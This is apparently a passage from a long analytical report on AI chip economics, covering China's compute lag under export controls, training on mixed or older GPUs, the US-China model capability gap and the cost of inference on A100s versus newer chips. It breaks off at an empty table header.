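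Horinger also needs a lot of power for its compute. It has 170 MW for computing equipment, or about 2.1 kW per H100e. An eight-chip B200 server needs about 0.8 kW per H100e, although the Horinger figure also covers equipment outside the servers. A developer that relies on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips must therefore build much more power and cooling capacity for the same compute, and those are often the slowest parts of a data centre to finish.

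Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. An American site passed that size by February 2025, so Horinger would be about three years behind, a year more than in August 2026. One unconfirmed report suggests that the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings, which could change this comparison.

### What a fivefold price costs in years

Grey-market vendors in Shenzhen were asking at least five times the US price for B300 servers in November 2026. At that markup, a laboratory with the budget for five servers at the US price can buy one. Another measure of the loss is the number of years since an ordinary buyer last got so little computing power for the same money.

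Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. The answer for a fivefold price is therefore

ln 5 ÷ ln 1.49 ≈ 4.0 years

The lag is 5.2 years at a growth rate of 36% and 3.2 years at 66%, the two ends of Epoch's 90% interval. At the older grey-market prices of 1.5 to 2 times the US level, the lag was 1.0 to 1.7 years.

The prices of individual chips support an estimate of about four years for the lag. Epoch puts the performance per dollar of the GB300, the version of the B300 in NVIDIA's large racks, at 2.3 times that of an H100 at its 2025 price. Dividing that by five gives 0.47 for the Shenzhen buyer. On the same measure, an A100 at its early 2023 price offered 0.63, so the Shenzhen buyer gets worse value than someone who bought an A100 nearly four years earlier.

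The H20, the lawful alternative, scored only 0.32, so on this measure a B300 at five times the US price was still better value than an H20 at its normal price. Much of that advantage comes from the B300's fast 4-bit mode. At 8 bits, the B300 would score about 0.31 at the grey-market price, almost the same as the H20.

The growth rate is the weakest part of the conversion from price to years. Performance per dollar improved by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. At the faster rate, paying five times the price would be equivalent to being 2.3 years behind. Epoch's newsletter used a historical rate of about 30% a year, which would make the lag six years. The performance-per-dollar estimates also assume one typical price for most chips and count Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies paid their suppliers, which raises the average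 above what most buyers could get. The estimates end in 2025, before memory shortages pushed up the price of new servers.

The four-year figure compares the Shenzhen buyer with ordinary buyers who had the same budget in the past, whereas compute lag compares a buyer with a leader whose budget is growing. A fifth as much compute adds ln 5 ÷ ln 2.5, or 1.8 years, to a buyer's compute lag. This is less than four years because the leader's compute grows through higher spending as well as better chips.

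A company that spends the same amount on chips every year falls further and further behind the leader, even if it pays no premium. Better chips eventually make its total computing power grow by about 49% a year, while the leader's grows by 150%. At those rates, the lag grows by almost seven months a year. After a little over three years, this would add as much lag as paying the Shenzhen price.

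## Training and research at the frontier on older or scarce chips

A buyer who can only get older chips can often make up for their lower speed by using more of them. This works least well for large training runs.

### Why the slowest chip sets the pace

In each step of training, every chip processes its share of the text and calculates how the model's parameters should change, and then the chips combine their results. They can't start the next step until the slowest chip has finished. If one of 10,000 chips takes 20% longer than the rest, the whole run can take 20% longer.

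Developers usually divide the work in several ways at once. In *data parallelism*, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, process different text and merge their results at the end of each training step. In *tensor parallelism*, chips share the calculations within each layer of the model and swap results after every layer, so they need links as fast as NVLink. In *pipeline parallelism*, each group of chips holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its output to the next group. A slow chip delays its whole pipeline, and that pipeline delays all the others when they merge their results.

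These delays are common even among identical chips. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,079 jobs that ByteDance ran on at least 128 GPUs each between January and May 2024. It simulated how long each job would have taken without slow chips, and found that 42.5% of the jobs took at least 10% longer than their simulated time. The worst jobs wasted 45% of their computing power. The delays more often came from unequal blocks of layers, or from some chips having longer texts to process, and seldom from faulty machines. Mixed hardware played no part because ByteDance gives each job only one type of GPU.

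Adding old chips to new ones can slow a training run. At 16 bits, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second and an A100 performs 312 trillion. If 1,000 of each share the work equally, all 2,000 run at the A100's speed and together reach 624,000 trillion operations per second, compared with 989,000 trillion for the H100s alone.

Older chips also lack the newer number formats. Training needs floating-point numbers, which the A100 can't process at 8 bits, so it has to train at 16 bits. For a developer who trains at 8 bits, an A100 is equivalent to only about 0.16 of an H100, half its H100e rating. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, while a B300 can perform up to 7.6 times as many operations per second at 4 bits as an H100 can at 8. If developers move more of their training to 4 bits, the H100 will fall much further behind newer chips.

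### Matching 10,000 B200s with H100s

Suppose a developer wants enough H100s to train as fast as 10,000 B200s in eight-chip servers. On arithmetic alone, at 8 bits, the number is

10,000 × 4,500 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 22,700

A larger cluster also loses more time to communication. When Meta trained Llama 3, each H100 delivered about 430 trillion operations per second in a cluster of 8,192 and about 400 trillion in a cluster of 16,384. Doubling the number of chips therefore cost about 7% of each chip's speed. If every doubling beyond 10,000 chips costs the same, the developer needs about 25,000 H100s, which is 1.32 doublings:

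25,000 × 0.93^1.32 ≈ 22,700

| | 10,000 B200s | H100s, arithmetic alone | H100s, with communication losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 22,700 | 25,000 |
| Eight-chip servers | 1,250 | 2,840 | 3,130 |
| Server power, without cooling | 17.9 MW | 29.0 MW | 31.9 MW |
| Time between interruptions | 5 hours | 2.2 hours | 2 hours |

The last row assumes that every chip causes interruptions as often as Meta's H100s did. The 7% loss is also a rough guide. Meta kept the amount of text per step the same when it doubled the cluster, so each chip had less work between exchanges. A developer who can process more text per step would lose less. But NVIDIA's largest racks join 72 B200s by NVLink, while an H100 server joins only eight, so the H100s would be at a greater disadvantage against those racks.

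At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 14 MW costs about $15 million a year, which is small next to the roughly $600 million that 10,000 B200s would cost at the price inferred earlier. It is probably harder to find a site with nearly twice the power, and more than 3,000 matching servers to put in it, than to pay for the extra electricity.

A100s would be a much worse substitute. Matching the B200s at 16 bits would take about 72,000 A100s and 59 MW of power, before any communication losses. If the B200s trained at 8 bits while the A100s had to stay at 16, this would double to 144,000 chips and 117 MW. The used supercomputer that a vendor listed on eBay in October 2026 had 9,600 A100s, enough to match about 1,300 B200s training at 16 bits, or half as many training at 8 bits.

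### Training one model on several kinds of chip

A developer without enough identical chips can train a single model on a mix of different chips. Most methods rely on pipeline parallelism and give the slower chips fewer layers, so every group finishes at about the same time. Only the output of each block has to pass between different kinds of chip, so a slow link there slows training relatively little.

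In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-billion-parameter model at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on a mixed cluster of 1,024 chips, 256 each of four unnamed types. They compared its speed with the combined speed of four separate clusters, one for each chip type. The mixed cluster reached 77% of that total when it processed 2 million tokens per step, as each separate cluster did, and 104% when it processed 8 million. It would have reached only 43% if every chip had worked at the pace of the slowest type.

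The result above 100% is possible because the researchers assigned the early layers, which need the most memory, to chips with plenty of it. This freed the other chips from time-consuming ways of saving memory. But when steps grow beyond some size, a model learns less from each token, so a developer who can't make the steps larger should expect a result closer to 77%.

The same experiment shows why a chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to its usefulness in training. The chip type with the fastest arithmetic ranked third of the four, largely because it had just 32 GB of memory.

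Planning a run on mixed GPUs is difficult. Tao, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Tangram* that for a 40-layer model on 512 GPUs, using two types of GPU instead of one multiplies the number of possible plans by about ten trillion. Their program groups similar GPUs together, plans for each group separately and then joins the groups into a pipeline. Compared with an equal split, it cut the time per step on eight A100s and eight H100s from 34 seconds to 23 for one model, but only from 18 seconds to 16 for another.

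Adding old chips sometimes doesn't speed up training, even with good planning. In another *Tangram* test, four A100s took 32 seconds per step. Adding eight V100s reduced this to 20 seconds. Four more V100s with half the memory brought no further improvement because the network between servers was slow, so the program left them out.

Several papers report large speed-ups on clusters that mix chip types. *Rethinking Dynamic Networks and Heterogeneous Computing with Automatic Parallelization* (2025) found that an uneven split of the work was 1.74 to 4.69 times as fast as an equal one when recent gaming GPUs ran alongside old V100s, but only 1% to 3% faster when the two types of GPU were similar. *Zorse* (2025) reports training 1.5 to 4 times as fast as other systems for mixed clusters. These figures reflect how badly simpler methods perform on mixed clusters, and don't measure how close the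 better methods come to the speed of a cluster of identical chips.

Chips from different makers can also train a model together. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) connected a server of eight NVIDIA H200s to one with eight AMD MI325Xs and reached 94% to 98% of the all-NVIDIA speed, apparently measured per chip. The AMD server was nearly as fast on its own, so the test is weak evidence about combining fast chips with slow ones. It also involved only two servers, and training often froze while the engineers were developing the system.

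#### Moving a job between clusters

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion parameters, on 9 trillion tokens, moving the training between five types of chip. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the company's paper on the work, reports a cost of about 6.35 million yuan per trillion tokens on the fastest chips and 5.08 million on a lower-specification system, a saving of 20%.

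Older NVIDIA chips probably don't explain this saving. Ant did not name its chips, but one matches the published speed and memory of an A100, and another matches those of an H800. At Ant's hourly costs, the A100-like chip cost 15% more per operation than the H800-like one. Only one of the four slower types cost less per operation than the H800-like chip, by about a third.

Ant also let chips train without staying in step. Groups of chips trained separately before merging their changes, so a fast group could complete more steps than a slow one. Ant calculates that this could make training up to 66% faster. But the groups' versions of the model can diverge, and Lin and colleagues note that developers have been slow to adopt looser synchronisation because they worry about model quality. Moving training between chips carries a similar risk, since Ant found that tiny rounding differences can add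 up to significantly different results over a long run.

### Most research compute goes to experiments

The final training run for a released model accounts for a small part of a developer's research spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending on research and development compute.

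| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The rest went to testing ideas at various scales, generating training data, and training models that the companies never released. The shares are estimates, because Denain and Wu had to infer the cost of each final run from the model's likely training compute. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models.

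Many of these experiments are small enough for older chips. Of the ByteDance jobs that used at least 128 GPUs, about 68% used fewer than 256, and only 3.6% used 5,000 or more. A laboratory can run one such experiment on H100s and another on A100s without connecting the two clusters, so it doesn't need 25,000 identical chips. A slow cluster delays only the experiment running on it.

Some research is harder to divide into small jobs. Some methods work well in a small model but fail in a large one, so developers have to test the promising ones at a larger scale. They also want results quickly, since one experiment often determines the next. No laboratory has published how much of its experimental compute goes to small jobs, and ByteDance's count of jobs doesn't show this, because a few very large jobs can use most of the chips.

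The total amount of compute therefore matters even when each experiment is small. OpenAI spent 18 times as much as Z.ai on final runs and about 24 times as much on other research compute. Cheap older chips could help Z.ai test more ideas, but it would need a great many to test as many ideas as OpenAI can.

### What Chinese developers have trained, and on which chips

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of training with restricted supply. DeepSeek trained it in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours over roughly eight weeks. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

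V3's design greatly reduced the computing it needed. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits. Its engineers also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips, partly to cope with the H800's slower links.

DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence that developers can keep up using old chips. It was trained on H800s, a slightly restricted version of the H100, which was still the standard chip for large training runs in early 2024. A developer limited to A100s would have needed more than six times as many chips to match the H800s' 8-bit speed.

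Developers have since used Chinese-made chips for larger training runs. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a laboratory at state-owned China Telecom describes training a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910Cs. By ChinaTalk's conversion, these equal about 6,300 H100s, three times the size of DeepSeek's cluster for V3. The laboratory also says it is training a trillion-parameter model.

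China Telecom's engineers designed the model around the 910C, which is good at multiplying large grids of numbers but has relatively limited memory bandwidth. They chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster. The published evaluations show that a large Ascend cluster can train such a model, but they measure speed rather than the model's quality.

Some developers rely mainly on rented chips. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud companies, and Z.ai appears to get most of its research compute from outside suppliers. The Information reported that DeepSeek used smuggled chips for a later model, but this remains unconfirmed.

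Chinese developers report a shortage of chips. Ant's researchers wrote in 2025 that many laboratories faced "persistent shortages" of high-performance chips, partly because the same chips had to serve customers at busy times. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said in 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening. Companies have a commercial interest in making such statements, which can support requests for subsidies or looser rules, but Ant's use of five kinds of chip is consistent with its account of a shortage.

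### How many months Chinese models are behind

The *capability gap* is the time since an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Estimates for 2026 depend on the tests used. In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The model looked only two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen for its own report. CAISI's figure is more reliable because the agency chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that were not public, which developers could not easily have prepared for. However, a US agency also has an interest in the outcome.

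Open-weight models provide another comparison because the leading ones are mostly Chinese. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), found that they were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On a broader set of tests, Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months between January and late May 2026.

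When Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out in July, it beat the leading American models in one ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models in cyberattack tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20.

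#### Gaps in per cent

Reports that the gap has almost disappeared usually give it as a percentage of a score. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the leading American model was only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and the state-run China Daily put it at about 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

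A small percentage gap in test scores can represent several months of progress. In early 2026, open-weight models were 8 points behind the leading models on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. The leading models scored more than 150, so the gap was only about 5%. But Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months. Epoch's direct measurement of the lag for the same period was four months, perhaps because scores were rising faster than average.

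Tests that measure the lag directly in time put it at roughly four to eight months in mid-2026. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested a lag of up to nine months, only slightly more than CAISI had measured in May. All these figures compare released models, so the true gap will be larger than the published one if American developers hold back their best models for longer.

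### Why the capability gap is shorter than the compute lag

The leading American developers have far more computing power than their Chinese rivals. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If the leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a rival with a tenth as much is 2.5 years behind in compute. That is several times longer than the gap in capability.

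Better training methods account for much of the difference. They reduce the compute needed to reach a given level, so a follower with fewer chips can reach it sooner. If the leader has *k* times as much compute, both sides' compute grows by a factor *g* a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor *e* a year, then

capability lag = ln k ÷ ln (g × e)

With a tenfold difference, 2.5-fold annual growth and an assumed threefold annual improvement in methods, the lag is ln 10 ÷ ln 7.5 years, or about 14 months. This optimistically assumes that the follower learns each new method as soon as the leader does, but published research, staff who change jobs and knowing that something is possible all help it catch up. Epoch AI notes that several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less training compute.

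Rented and smuggled chips narrow the gap in compute itself. ChinaTalk's central estimate of 2.8 million H100e for China includes about 1 million rented abroad and 450,000 smuggled. Without them, China would have just under half as much compute. By the same formula, losing both would eventually add four or five months to the capability lag.

#### The dispute over distillation

*Distillation* here means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, and says MiniMax alone collected more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that these could have contained about 100 billion tokens. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with only about 4 billion tokens.

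Distillation saves far more compute on some tasks than on others. When developers trained smaller models on R1's answers, they needed several times less compute to reach a given score on a science test, and at least hundreds of times less on a mathematics test. Epoch tentatively guesses that across a wider range of tasks, distillation cuts compute severalfold, but less than tenfold. If it cuts compute threefold, a tenfold disadvantage in compute shrinks to 3.3-fold, and the formula gives a capability lag of about seven months. That matches the measured average, but other combinations of assumptions would too.

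Kimi K3's uneven results have added to the dispute. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and that K3's weak cybersecurity results support the accusation. Public versions of American models have safeguards against cybersecurity tasks, so a model distilled from one would have few examples to learn from. Moonshot may instead have put less effort into these skills, and the test results fit either explanation.

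Distillation can only partly make up for a shortage of compute. Models develop much of their reasoning ability through reinforcement learning, in which they practise on problems and learn from the results, and developers still need compute for that. Distillation also can't make a model better than the one it learns from, and it would become less useful if American developers offered their strongest models only to selected customers.

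### Does scarcity slow frontier research?

Chinese developers have produced models within a year of the best American ones despite restricted chip supply. The restrictions have probably slowed them, but the delay is hard to measure because nobody can observe what they would have built with unlimited chips. They have spent engineering time working around slow links and incompatible chips, and have had less compute for experiments.

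The strongest objection is that the gap narrowed by some measures during 2026, four years after the controls began. But Chinese developers were adding computing power for most of that time, including H20s, smuggled Blackwells and rented chips. Their progress therefore shows how they performed under leaky controls, and is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the controls worked.

The latest restrictions will also take time to have an effect, because turning newly shipped chips into a finished model can take more than a year. The Chinese models of 2026 therefore mostly reflect compute that developers obtained before the November rule on remote access. If the rule holds, its effects are more likely to appear in models from 2027 and 2028.

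Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. If an American leader's compute triples each year while a Chinese rival's doubles, a tenfold gap grows to 15-fold after one year and more than 22-fold after two. Under the earlier assumption about better methods, each such year would add roughly two months to the capability lag.

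### University researchers

University researchers work with older and scarcer chips even where no export rule applies. In a 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Newer evidence from published papers suggests that the typical project is still small.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examines the GPUs that researchers reported using in papers at leading language-processing conferences. Among papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the share using only one or two fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025, when 11.7% used nine or more. The median paper's computing capacity rose from about 91 trillion operations per second to 1,248 trillion, equal to the 16-bit speed of four A100s, which first shipped in 2020.

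Capacity therefore grew almost 14-fold in five years, or about 69% a year. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that, over a longer period, the training compute of notable AI models has doubled roughly every five months, which is more than fivefold growth a year. Researchers' equipment is improving quickly, but they are still falling further behind the frontier. The conference figures probably overstate universities' capacity, because some of the papers come from companies. About half of the 2025 papers gave no usable GPU count.

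*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that the median project lasted 123 days. Four A100s running nonstop for that long would do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as one H800 does in 3,700 hours. DeepSeek-V3's final training run, small by American standards, used about 750 times as many H800-hours.

Universities can do many useful projects within these limits, such as studying released models, adapting them to new tasks or trying out new methods in small models. They also keep very old hardware in use. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found V100s still running work that didn't need newer features. But universities can't easily test whether a method still works in a frontier model. In 2024, companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and Epoch AI found none from universities.

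Researchers disagree about how much limited computing power harms academic work. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* found that institutions with more computing power tended to receive more citations, though citations were less closely tied to the number of GPUs. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* reaches a more cautious conclusion, stated in its title. Better-funded institutions also attract more staff and attention, so the correlation doesn't show that the chips caused the additional citations.

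Renting could solve part of the problem. At the September 2026 price, four H100s for a 123-day project would cost about $39,000, which some research grants could cover. Shared national computers are another option, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that a small group, the most research-intensive US universities, accounted for about 70% of users and three-quarters of the computing time from 2014 to 2023. Researchers elsewhere used much less, even though they are less likely to have good hardware of their own.

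## Routine workloads on older chips

Most AI users only send requests to a model that has already been trained. Its operator can answer these requests with servers that have no connection to one another, so an old server doesn't slow down newer ones the way it would in synchronised training. It only has to answer its own users fast enough, at a competitive cost.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

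A model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the prompt, a stage called *prefill*, and takes in all the tokens together. One pass through the model's parameters serves thousands of tokens, so the chip spends most of its time on arithmetic. Each token takes about two operations per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a 10,000-token prompt, the total is

2 × 70 billion × 10,000 = 1,400 trillion operations

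At 8 bits, an H100 needs at least 0.7 seconds for this and an A100 at least 2.2.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called *decode*. Because the chip rereads the parameters for every token, a single conversation has an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of parameters read per token

For the same model at 8 bits, this gives

A100: 2,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 29 tokens per second

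H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48 tokens per second

The H100 can therefore read prompts 3.2 times as fast as the A100 but write answers only 1.7 times as fast.

kipply (2022), in *Transformer Inference Arithmetic*, found that a very simple model of inference speed fits measured results well. Current systems can fall far short of the bandwidth limit, though. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives one reason: memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation of chip, while the delay before the data starts to arrive has not improved. That delay takes up a larger share of the time on a fast chip, which narrows the old chip's disadvantage a little further.

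Serving many users in one batch raises a chip's total output far above the limit for one conversation. *The Real Cost of AI Inference in 2026*, a guide from a GPU rental company, gives 1,500 to 2,500 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model on one H100, which is 30 to 50 times the single-conversation limit. As the batch grows, arithmetic takes up more of the time, and the H100's speed advantage over the A100 rises from 1.7 times towards 3.2 times.

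### When an A100 produces cheaper tokens

The cost of a token is the chip's hourly rent divided by the tokens it produces in an hour. When bandwidth is the limit, the A100 is cheaper per token if the H100 rents for more than 1.7 times as much. The cloud company Spheron lists the A100 at $1.64 an hour and the H100 at $2.90, a ratio of 1.77. At those rents, a single conversation with the 70-billion-parameter model costs $15.90 per million tokens on the A100 and $16.80 on the H100, though batching makes both far cheaper.

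The A100's cost advantage is small and depends on the rents. If renting an H100 costs 1.85 times as much as renting an A100, the A100's tokens would be about 10% cheaper. At the late-2025 rents given earlier, the ratio was below 1.6 and the H100 was slightly cheaper. When arithmetic speed is the limit, the A100 costs about 1.8 times as much per operation as the H100 at Spheron's rents.

Number formats can also reverse the result. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so an operator may run the model on it at 16 bits. The model then needs two A100s to fit in memory, and they must read 140 GB for each token. The limit falls to 14 tokens per second per chip, less than a third of the H100's, and each token costs almost twice as much as on the H100. *The Real Cost of AI Inference in 2026* gives the missing format as the reason the A100 often loses on cost per token despite its low rent.

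An operator can avoid part of this penalty by storing the parameters at 8 or even 4 bits and converting them to 16 bits as the chip uses them. The A100 then generates answers at its full speed again. But it still does the arithmetic at 16 bits, which is less than a sixth as fast as an H100 working at 8 bits, so it remains slow at processing long prompts.

The H20 can read 4 TB of memory per second, which allows it to generate 57 tokens per second with the same model, a fifth more than the H100. But it would take 4.7 seconds to process the 10,000-token prompt, almost seven times as long as the H100.

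Some operators run the two stages on different hardware. In December 2026, NVIDIA and the chipmaker Cerebras announced a system in which GB300s process the prompts and Cerebras' chips generate the answers, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026). The companies gave no benchmarks. An operator could pair new chips with A100s or H20s in the same way if the network can quickly move each conversation's record from one to the other.

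### Ornn's case for the A100

Ornn's September 2026 study, *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, examines what it costs to produce text on four kinds of rented chip. It covers Llama 2 70B, a dense model that uses all of its parameters for every token, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a sparse model that uses only 5.1 billion of its roughly 120 billion. The table gives the cost per million output tokens.

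| Model and use | A100 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, full use | $0.28 (estimate) | $0.26 | $0.32 | $0.16 |
| Dense, base case | $0.75 (estimate) | $0.68 | $0.81 | $0.39 |
| Sparse, full use | $0.12 | $0.27 | $0.35 | $0.15 |
| Sparse, base case | $0.29 | $0.64 | $0.98 | $0.47 |

"Full use" assumes the chip works through a queue at top speed, while the base case is closer to a live service. The B200 is by far the cheapest on the dense model. On the sparse model, the A100 is cheaper than all three newer chips, including the B200, which came out more than four years later.

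The sparse result probably overstates the A100's advantage. In Ornn's figures, which combine third-party measurements made with different software and settings, the H100's tokens cost 2.25 times as much as the A100's. If the H100 had also been 1.7 times as fast, as its bandwidth allows, its rent would have had to be 3.8 times the A100's. The ratio between Spheron's list prices is less than half that. The H100 must therefore have performed well below its potential, at least relative to the A100, and better software could change the ranking.

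SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* is also less favourable to older chips. In its figures, the same sparse model costs $0.03 per million tokens to run on a B200 and $0.12 on an H100, when each user gets 117 tokens per second. Even if an A100 cost less than half as much per token as the H100, as in Ornn's figures, it would still cost more than the B200. SemiAnalysis counts prompt tokens as well as output and uses a large owner's costs, so its dollar amounts aren't comparable with Ornn's. Using owners' costs instead of rents also favours the B200, because its rent in 2026 included a large scarcity premium.

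Ornn's data on the rental market are harder to dismiss. Between March and September 2026, the share of available A100s that customers rented rose from 74% to 90%, while the number available rose 13%. This means the number rented rose by about 37%. The spot price rose 20% over the same period. The data cover only the on-demand providers that Ornn tracks, so they exclude A100s that owners use themselves or rent out on long contracts.

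Ornn does not claim that open models caused the increase. Customers may have settled for A100s because they couldn't get newer chips, in which case they would leave once newer chips were plentiful again. Ornn's five-year price for an A100 is 80% of its one-month price, compared with 60% for the H100 and 54% for the B200. This suggests more lasting demand for the A100, but Ornn's analysts set those prices and nobody has to trade at them. Ornn also sells such price data, so it benefits if lenders and owners are interested in long contracts on old chips.

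### Why long agent sessions favour new chips

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running a program and fixing errors. Each step adds to a history that the model needs for the next one. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) tested many kinds of chip by replaying recordings of their colleagues' sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In the runs with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request contained 88,000 tokens of input and produced 413 tokens of output. A tenth of requests had more than 272,000 tokens of input.

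The chip can keep a record of the session's history in memory, called the *KV cache*, to avoid processing the whole history again at every step. The memory left over after loading the model therefore determines how many sessions a server can handle. A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB at 4 bits. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, which leaves 140 GB for sessions. Eight B300s have up to 2,304 GB, which leaves about 1,800 GB, so the newer server has about 13 times the room for sessions with 3.6 times the memory.

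When a record no longer fits in the chip's memory, the server can discard it and process the history again. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, so reprocessing 88,000 tokens takes at least 4.4 seconds on an H100 at 8 bits, or 28 seconds on an A100 at 16 bits. The server can also move records to its ordinary memory, which is slower. Quilici and colleagues found that an H200 server was competitive with the B200 per dollar when it served few sessions of this model. Under heavier loads it ran short of memory, and relying on ordinary memory made users wait too long.

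Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) presents in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, captures these differences better than arithmetic speed does. It estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip can do, in GB300 equivalents, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). A GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but about 25 times its capacity for running agents. Fast links between chips account for part of the gap. The GB300, which shares such links with 71 others, has about 1.9 times the capacity of a chip of the same generation in an eight-chip server.

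A stock of 100,000 H100s equals 40,000 GB300s in arithmetic speed but only 4,000 in capacity for running agents.

The same effect appears in the world total. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity grew 4.6-fold for running agents and 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing. Newer chips account for most of the difference. A country or company that adds only older chips can therefore fall further behind in running agents than in H100-equivalents.

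#### How well tests support the index

The index's 25-fold figure comes from a model and applies to one kind of work, but tests on real hardware also show large gaps. Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 running at 4 bits gave 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100 on the open model Qwen3.5. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports how many coding agents a system can run per megawatt without making users wait too long. NVIDIA calculated from those results that its GB300 racks could support up to 20 times as many agents as the H200 at the strictest of three service levels.

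Unequal tuning exaggerates that result by an unknown amount. NVIDIA submitted the settings for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warned that the H200 might have more room to improve. Software can matter more than the chip. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) describes an AMD chip that ran one model 19 times as fast in May as in February, after three code changes. The software company doubleAI reports in *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) that its tuned B200s beat every comparable published result for the GB300.

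However, engineers tune software for new chips first. Quilici and colleagues say that NVIDIA and the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, had not focused on making Kimi K3 run well on Hopper chips. Owners of older chips can do the tuning themselves, but a small cloud company with a few hundred A100s may not have the staff. Without them, part of the gap that better software could close will remain.

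More storage may be a cheaper remedy. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the neocloud Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on eight B300s. Keeping old session records on fast drives increased output 3.7-fold, because the chips no longer had to reprocess the same histories. The share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. The method might also help older servers, since they have even less memory, but the test didn't include any, and WEKA has a commercial interest in the result.

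Blackwell may soon have the same problem. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports NVIDIA's own measurements, in which a Rubin rack produced up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as a GB300 rack on agent work. Even if the typical gain is only tenfold, an operator short of power would have a strong reason to move agents to Rubin and use Blackwell chips for other work.

### Which jobs suit older chips

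EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a British benchmark, states that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same." The table sorts common jobs by how well A100s and H100s suit them.

| Job | What matters most | Suitability of A100s and H100s |
|---|---|---|
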